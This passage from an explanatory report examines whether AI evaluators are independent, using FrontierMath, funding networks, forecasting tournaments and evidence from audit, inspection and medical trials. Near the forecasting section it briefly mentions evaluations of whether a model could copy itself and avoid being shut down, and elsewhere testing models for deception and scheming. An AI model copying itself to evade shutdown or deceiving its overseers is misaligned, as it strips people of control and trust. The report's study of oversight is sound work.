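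Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post, called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which it was still developing.

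Several people who commented on the post worried that, even without training on the solutions, a developer could test successive versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. OpenAI staff denied having used the benchmark to guide o3's development. The episode shows that OpenAI had a privileged position and that the public learned of it late, but not that OpenAI misused that position.

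### When a developer's score and an independent score differ

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, in which the model scored about 10%. With a few hundred problems in each test, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even 8 points, so something else must explain most of the difference.

A TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished gives two ordinary explanations. OpenAI's chief research officer had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation on each problem. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public also used less computing power. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score alongside the 25%. The problems may have changed too, since Epoch was still finalising some of them in January.

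The gap isn't good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, the released model would probably have benefited too, because OpenAI had access to most of the benchmark. A better test for leakage is whether a model does worse on problems its developer hasn't seen.

OpenAI's earlier model o1 raised a similar problem. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed how the benchmark was run. Reiter thinks the change was perhaps defensible in itself but made any comparison with other systems invalid. Cases like these attract attention because the gaps are large, so they cannot show how much developers' scores usually differ from independent ones.

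*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold does not account for chance variation, and the organisations in each case may not include the model's developer.

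These headline figures don't show how much developers' and outsiders' scores differ on average, or which are higher. A fair comparison would require the same model version, prompts and computing budget on both sides, and developers seldom publish enough detail for that. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the developers' reports contained none. It therefore still appears to be an open question whether developers' scores are systematically higher under matched conditions.

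### Remedies and how they fail

Held-out questions protect against memorised answers and against tuning a model to a particular test. An evaluator can check for either by comparing a model's score on problems its developer has seen with its score on problems the developer has not seen. The unseen problems may be harder, so the evaluator should subtract the same difference for a rival model whose developer has seen neither set. If OpenAI's model scored 30% on the seen problems and 22% on the unseen ones, and a rival model scored 26% and 25%, the estimated advantage from access would be 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points.

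This check is weak because only 50 problems are held out. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between its scores on 250 seen and 50 unseen problems would usually not be statistically significant, even before allowing for error in the rival's scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that in this tier, the benchmark's hardest, Epoch held out only 20 of the 48 problems used for testing and OpenAI had the other 28.

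Held-out questions can also leak, because testing a model through its developer's service sends them to that company's computers. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. Under Epoch's arrangement, OpenAI received the questions even for the 50 held-out problems.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. For a year and a half, the original benchmark had therefore understated models' abilities, without much favouring one developer over another.

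If Chatbot Arena published the results of every variant a developer submitted, readers could see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it for that selection. But a developer could test variants elsewhere, for example with its own paid raters, and submit only the winner. It could also stop offering unreleased models for outside testing if every poor result became public. Developers would still have unequal access to user data, so the site would also need to limit what it shares or offer the same data to everyone.

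Disclosing who funded a benchmark helps readers consider the funder's interests, but the disclosure has to come early and include any access the funder has to the benchmark. The December 2024 acknowledgement credited OpenAI's support but omitted that OpenAI had the solutions, which mattered more for interpreting o3's score. A confidentiality clause delayed disclosure until after the result had made headlines. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can now take OpenAI's advantage into account, but rival developers still don't have the same access.

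## Surveys of who evaluates frontier AI and what they assume

Researchers who have tried to map the whole field of AI evaluators agree that it is small. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. It put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart had far less.

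The named figures add up to roughly 140 to 170 people. The rest of the estimate depends on smaller groups and on government staff whose numbers the paper doesn't give. The estimate covers only dedicated specialists, so it leaves out ordinary cybersecurity auditors and academics who test public chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, had also described the field as young, with few third-party organisations.

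Most of these specialists work in a few rich countries. The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 with eight members, all in the United States and the United Kingdom. Governments run a separate network of ten members, and Kenya is the only African member. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports no known third-party tests of Chinese models before their release.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers. A developer that wants three outside opinions may therefore have to get them from organisations that share a donor or whose staff used to work together.

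### Who controls an evaluation

An organisation can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework to distinguish the two. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models. Access covers the terms on which others provide those resources, and adequacy is whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose. Independence depends on who holds the two kinds of authority.

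Adan and colleagues searched more than 200 sources on AI evaluation in Africa and found 12 projects that met their criteria. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Arrangement | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal; two not assessed |
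| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or no models run | 5 | Partial; two projects only reviewed others' work |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

Controlling only the design never gave more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. One study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but a team in Barcelona designed and analysed it.

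To find out whether poverty explained the pattern, the researchers also coded the role of every government institute in three international joint tests, which gave 29 records. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the three, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the most recent test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could check the Kiswahili results but didn't control the scoring tools, and India was not a member.

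One coding rule limits how well the framework can measure donors' influence. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they treat free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control. A Ugandan project with a foundation grant could therefore score high on independence, even though critics of the larger Western evaluators think grants are the main problem.

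### Donors, charities and careers

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that donors, charities, developers and evaluators form a single network. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among these organisations. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, which funds a large share of AI safety work. In Bak-Coleman's view, putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't remove the investor's influence, and the public would not accept the same arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

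Bak-Coleman's examples come from the AI Evaluator Forum, which had grown to twelve members by November 2026. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, has worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists him as a contributor from an AI insurance company. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build a graph of these connections and invites corrections. Bak-Coleman also acknowledges that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are largely outside the network.

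*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would explain, with the same philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring. The comparison with chance matters because any graph of shared donors and employers will look dense in a field of a few hundred people. Some developers also fund organisations that help evaluate them. The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and the concentration may mean that few donors were interested in the subject. There appears to be no comparable count of evaluators' previous employers, so the evidence for a revolving door is limited to individual careers.

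METR's published list of funders supports part of Bak-Coleman's account. It includes Longview's pooled funds, but also the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on effective altruist money. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, has also invited proposals to improve capability evaluations. Effective altruist donors therefore have a way to fund evaluation work, but the invitation doesn't show which evaluators took their money.

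METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models for free. As worded, the ban on donations covers employees but not outside investors, the donors Bak-Coleman worries about. Some of those investors have reportedly moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Bak-Coleman expects METR's reply and thinks it misses the point, because the public must also be able to believe that an evaluator is independent.

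METR lists the UK institute among its funders, and the two organisations are also partners. If they agree about a model, readers shouldn't treat that as agreement between two unconnected sources.

Evaluators defend the movement of staff more openly. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts hold shares in frontier companies and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

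Politicians and companies took up the criticism in September 2026. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, is married to one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

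The suggested alternatives also have interests of their own. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, sells evaluations to clients. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would make direct competitors the evaluators. An evaluator from outside the movement might still notice different problems. For example, Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations ignore how often a model introduces security flaws into the software it writes.

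### Ties and changed findings

Bak-Coleman and Curi document relationships, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* documents funding. None of them identifies an evaluation whose result changed because of a relationship or funding. Bak-Coleman does not claim to, since the argument is about whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement. Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and this evidence concerns appearance.

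Evidence that an evaluator lacks independence in fact could be a draft whose conclusion softened after a donor or developer complained, a series of reports that became kinder after a former colleague joined the company, or a harsher conclusion reached from the same evidence by a second team without the tie. METR's ties to Anthropic give more reason to question its independence in fact than a shared donor does. The timing of Christiano's appointment addresses one specific objection, but not the wider complaint that evaluators and developers know each other socially.

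The lack of such evidence isn't strong reassurance either, because drafts and contracts are usually confidential and an evaluator with a shared worldview could be biased without any pressure. Knowing whether different groups judge the same risks differently helps in assessing that kind of bias.

### Whether group membership predicts judgments

Forecasting tournaments provide the most direct evidence. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance of various disasters, debated in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and that few people changed their minds.

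The institute ran a smaller follow-up in 2023 to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. The table gives median estimates. A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Question | Superforecasters or sceptics | Experts or concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
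| 2022: human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| 2022: catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| 2023: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before discussion | 0.10% | 25% |
| 2023: the same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| 2023: severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Effective altruism might explain part of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If attendance explained the whole gap, people who had attended would need to put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 30% on average, and everyone else at about zero. This rough estimate treats the groups' medians as averages. Such a split is too extreme to be likely, so expertise, self-selection or something else probably contributed. Half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested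 in the subject.

The follow-up can't settle the matter because its organisers chose people who already disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. Hedley also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, so this evidence about the network comes partly from people within it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is more useful for explaining why the disagreement lasts. It reports that the sceptics and the concerned group could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance on nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly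 and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the strongest candidates would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The strongest candidates included whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of this kind would persuade them more than theory. They were therefore prepared to rely on evaluators whose independence critics now dispute.

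People who accept the same test result can still reach different conclusions if they began with different beliefs. Suppose a result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, someone who began at a 0.12% chance of catastrophe should move to about 1.2%, and someone who began at 20% should move to about 71%. Both can report the result accurately and still disagree about whether the company should release the model. Group bias is therefore a greater risk in an overall safety judgment than in a count of completed tasks.

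The Forecasting Research Institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The experts had stronger links to effective altruism but were no worse at short-term forecasting overall. This doesn't show that either group is right about catastrophe, because a forecaster can correctly predict what models will be able to do and still be wrong about the consequences.

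### Inflated, minimised and neglected harms

Shared assumptions could make evaluators too alarmed. METR says in its mission statement that it expects AI to be able to do most of what humans can do at some point, and warns that humanity could lose control of such systems. An evaluator who shares these views may read an ambiguous log as a sign of scheming where a software tester would see a bug. Epoch AI's *Support us* responds to this sort of concern by saying that Epoch advocates no particular AI policy and that its staff hold diverse opinions.

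Other critics think evaluators are too permissive. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluation organisations let companies continue until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous, instead of requiring the companies to prove that it is safe. On this view, the field's working assumptions favour developers even if its members worry a lot about extinction. Both criticisms could be right, since an evaluator might exaggerate a distant danger and still accept a weak argument for releasing a current model.

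A group's interests also affect what it leaves untested. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. The researchers looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and scored each report from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because the researchers found the third-party papers by searching for these subjects. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not how good it is.

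The gaps within developers' reports are easier to interpret. Only 8% of the reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and third parties barely covered the subject. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that build models. One at a for-profit developer said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Commercial and political incentives can therefore explain much of the neglect without assuming that effective altruism influenced it.

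Reuel and colleagues excluded joint reports by METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise found that evaluators with access to non-public information concentrate on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Academics who study bias can do much of their work on public products, but nobody outside a company can measure its energy use or its moderators' pay without its records. People who want to see those records seldom get access, and the evaluators most likely to be given it usually don't look at them.

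This division of labour may be reasonable if an engineered pandemic would do far more harm than biased hiring advice. But that is a judgment about priorities, and a small group with similar concerns is doing much of the judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* checked its list of risks against 300 recent incidents and found that it covered all except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. Someone who lost work to a chatbot might define "very significant harm" differently.

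### A comparison that could measure group bias

A fair test would give the same case files to evaluators from several backgrounds, such as AI safety non-profits, security contractors, academics who study social harms and former employees of developers. Some files would contain planted dangers and others would only look alarming. Before opening the files, each evaluator would record how likely they thought a serious problem was. A group that overestimates risk would raise more false alarms, and a group that underestimates it would miss more planted dangers.

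Ties to a company need a further comparison, similar to the one researchers use for AI judges. Suppose evaluators with ties to company A clear 40% of its dangerous models and 25% of company B's. Evaluators with ties to B clear 30% of each. The estimated effect of ties is

(40 − 25) − (30 − 30) = 15 percentage points

The subtraction removes differences in how strict the two groups are and how hard each company's faults are to find. It leaves the net effect of loyalty and inside knowledge, which have opposite effects. Repeating the test with the companies' names hidden would help separate these two effects, as long as the evaluators couldn't guess the names from the files.

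Giving evaluators a prepared file can't show which harms they would neglect, because they don't choose what to examine. Instead, each group could write its own test plan for a new model before release. A year or two later, researchers could compare the plans with the harms that users, workers and regulators had reported. This would test what safety specialists overlook more fairly than it would test their fears, because rare catastrophes would seldom appear in the reports.

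## Evidence from financial audit, factory inspection and medicine

Researchers in other fields have tested how ties to a company affect the people who check it. The most useful studies compare the evaluator's verdict with something the evaluator did not control, such as a second measurement or a later product recall.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required many of its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms that the plants chose and paid. Under the scheme's safeguards, the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying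 about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while auditing a typical textile plant properly would cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers linked auditors' pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

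Near the end, the engineers checked plants in both groups. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| System | According to auditors | According to spot checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particles from boiler chimneys fell just inside the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of spot-check readings. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still making up readings.

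Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work changed the reports, since differences in honesty between firms can't explain a change within the same firm.

The plants also responded by cutting pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the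 old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show which of them produced the effect. In the model of repeat business described earlier, random assignment and central payment make an honest auditor less likely to lose work, and spot checks make a dishonest one more likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would work well alone. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could still invent readings, and if auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

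Some evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old one. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately, and auditors under the new system had already reported higher readings in the first year. Some proposals for AI evaluation would copy only the central fund, which might not produce a similar improvement.

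The spot checks would be the hardest part to transfer to frontier AI. A second team could rerun a test that counts completed tasks, but it has no instrument for measuring whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, and no legal limit to compare the result with. There would also be few reports to check. If an evaluator wrote ten reports a year and softened three, a random sample of two would include a softened report only 53% of the time, and the checker would still have to recognise it. If there were 100 reports and 30 were softened, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include several.

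### Bias that survives payment for accuracy

Many Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their readings were false. In 2010, Moore and colleagues ran experiments to look for a less deliberate bias. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules left room for argument. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037).

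The eight-point gap is modest, but the only difference was a statement about who had hired the auditors. They had no real client to please or contract to lose. They also had reasons to be strict, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The experiment also tested a possible remedy by requiring half the auditors to say what the right accounting would be before deciding whether to accept the company's version. This made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that evaluators can protect themselves by forming their own view first. With 130 usable sets of answers, though, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

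Two further experiments tested whether people could set a bias aside when paid to do so. In each, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. In one experiment, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. In the other, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents realised that their role had influenced them, but underestimated by how much.

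Agents had read their clients' valuations before giving their own, so anchoring on those figures may explain part of the gap. In the experiment that checked for this, the agents' role still affected their valuations after the researchers accounted for the clients' figures.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the hope of up to $10 in future business. The type of pay had no significant effect on their private valuations. Whether agents had chatted with their clients for a few minutes or never met them also had no significant effect. These results are weak evidence that large contracts or real friendships are harmless, because there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and condition, and a few minutes' conversation creates much less familiarity than months in the same office.

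Judging whether a frontier model is safe enough to release is more like these ambiguous cases than like taking a pollution reading. The experiments therefore suggest that paying evaluators a flat fee would not be enough to make them impartial if they still felt they were working for the developer. The experiments provide little evidence about how large the bias would be, because the participants had no colleagues to challenge them and no published report to defend.

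### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has much more evidence on funding, though it comes from comparisons of existing studies, not experiments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, combined papers that had compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that the treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to have conclusions that matched their results (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

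These ratios describe how often studies favoured a product, not how much they exaggerated its benefits. According to WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, 19 papers examined the size of the benefit, but their results varied and the reviewers could not combine them.

Standard checks for bias, such as those on randomisation and blinding, did not explain the difference. A company can run a trial carefully but compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a good rival at too low a dose. It can also run several sound trials and leave the disappointing ones unpublished. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these subtle biases.

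Some of the difference may not come from bias. Sponsors weren't assigned at random, and companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. This can't easily explain why conclusions match results less often in company-funded trials, because a drug that works should produce both good results and a good conclusion. But the evidence for this mismatch comes from only six papers.

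The lesson about test design transfers well to AI. A developer that pays for an evaluation may influence which benchmark the evaluator uses, which rival it includes and how much computing power each model gets. A reviewer who checks only whether the evaluator ran the tests correctly would miss this influence. The ratios do not transfer, because they come from thousands of studies in a field with much more standardised methods.

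AI evaluators could also compare results with conclusions. Someone who doesn't know who funded a report could read only its results section and write their own conclusion. If the published conclusions of developer-funded reports were consistently more favorable than the blind ones, that would be evidence of bias, even if nobody knew how safe the models were.

### Inspectors who return to the same place

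The evidence so far has been about payment and allegiance. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) also examines familiarity. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands met rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

Factories tend to improve between audits, so a simple comparison would make returning auditors look lenient. The researchers therefore compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for whether each was its second, third or later one. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Several features of an audit predicted a different number:

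| Feature of the audit | Associated change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Men and women on the team, instead of only men | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |

On these figures, the effect of a returning auditor is about as large as the effect of two training courses. More experienced auditors also reported more violations, though the gain shrank as their experience grew. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent returning auditors to better factories. But the researchers did not know how many violations each factory had. A returning auditor might have overlooked problems or learned which ones were too trivial to record.

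*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), a study of restaurant inspections in Florida, found a larger effect. A new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit, even after accounting for differences in inspectors' strictness. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay closer attention on a first visit. If so, the problem is boredom or habit more than friendship, and a rule against socialising would not fix it.

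Adjusting for strictness matters because inspectors vary widely in how strict they are. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, examined more than 14,000 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of drug factories. Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to take action against a factory, and others were 20% less likely. Training and experience explained part of the variation. When a new AI evaluator reaches a harsher verdict than the last one, the reason may therefore be a difference in strictness rather than the last one's familiarity with the developer. Distinguishing the two would require results from several evaluators of the same developer.

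Counting violations has another weakness, because a plant with fewer violations may really have improved (Medical Xpress, 2017). George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah therefore matched 4,767 FDA inspections at 2,244 medical device plants with 2,863 later product recalls (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

An inspection's outcome strongly predicted future recalls only if the investigator had never inspected the plant before. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that plant managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator. If so, familiarity affects managers as well as investigators. AI developers might also relax their standards if they learned which dangers a regular evaluator never tests for.

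The figure for third visits is less certain. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that only 171 of the inspections were third visits. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent the same person back to plants that already had problems.

INFORMS reports that rotating FDA investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. The estimate is based on past records because the FDA had not tried the policy. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that researchers have also recommended rotating investigators at drug plants to prevent complacency.

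These are the best measurements of familiarity with the people being checked, and they agree across three kinds of inspection, which makes a real effect on AI evaluators more plausible. But factory and restaurant inspectors make short visits and work from detailed checklists. An AI evaluator may need weeks to understand how a company trains and monitors its models, so replacing that person would lose more knowledge. Frontier AI also has no good equivalent of recalls. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm for years, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the evaluator was right to expect none.

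### Long service and rotation

Studies of company auditors disagree about whether long service helps or harms audits, and, as Moore and colleagues acknowledged, studies of compulsory rotation also have mixed results. Such disagreement would be expected if auditors find more errors as they get to know a client but report a smaller share of them. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of a client's errors in the first year and reports them all. By the third year the auditor finds 80% and reports nine-tenths of those, or 72% of all errors. By the seventh year the auditor finds 85% but reports only seven-tenths of those, or about 60% of all errors. Long service would then appear to improve audits in a study comparing the first year with the third, but to harm them in one comparing the third with the seventh.

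Companies choose whether to keep their auditors, which also confuses the comparison between long-serving and new ones. A well-run company may have no reason to change, so its long-serving auditor will look good. A company in trouble may switch auditors to find a more lenient one, which makes new auditors look bad. Compulsory rotation removes some of this choice, but the company usually still picks the replacement.

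Gujarat's old system shows that a time limit can achieve little when companies choose their own auditors. Auditors had to leave a plant after three years, yet false reports were common. The plant could hire another lenient firm, and the departing firm could look for work at other plants. The experiment did not test the three-year limit itself, so false reporting might have been even worse without it.

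Short and colleagues measured auditors' experience in the job separately from their familiarity with a factory. More experienced auditors reported more violations, while auditors who had visited the same factory before reported fewer. Rotating individual auditors ends their relationship with a client but still makes use of their experience. Short and colleagues point out that calls for rotation in finance have mostly been for rotating whole audit firms, which is more disruptive and may be unnecessary. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's books.

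An AI evaluation organisation could likewise rotate staff between developers while keeping its notes and test software. How long staff should stay with one developer would depend on what they learn there. Knowledge of how to prompt one model may be out of date within months, when the next model arrives, while knowledge of a company's security and decision-making probably lasts longer.

Rotation is also less effective in a small field. A new restaurant inspector may never have met the owner, but a new AI evaluator may have worked with the developer's staff or hope to join them. With only a few qualified teams, each would soon return to a developer it had already evaluated. Rotation might still restore some of the attention that Jin and Lee found on first visits, but it would do much less to bring in people without ties to the developer.

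## Rules on evaluator independence and their gaps

Company auditors work under detailed independence rules that regulators can enforce. Most rules for AI evaluators are voluntary, and many ask evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest rather than avoid them. These rules usually cover ties an evaluator has to the developer at the time of the test, but often leave out jobs the evaluator recently held there or hopes to get.

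### What company auditors may not do

The main US rule on auditor independence is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), sets a general standard and then lists specific restrictions. Under the general standard, auditors are not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they could not be objective and impartial. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, makes auditors check their own work, has them act as the client's managers or employees, or makes them advocates for the client.

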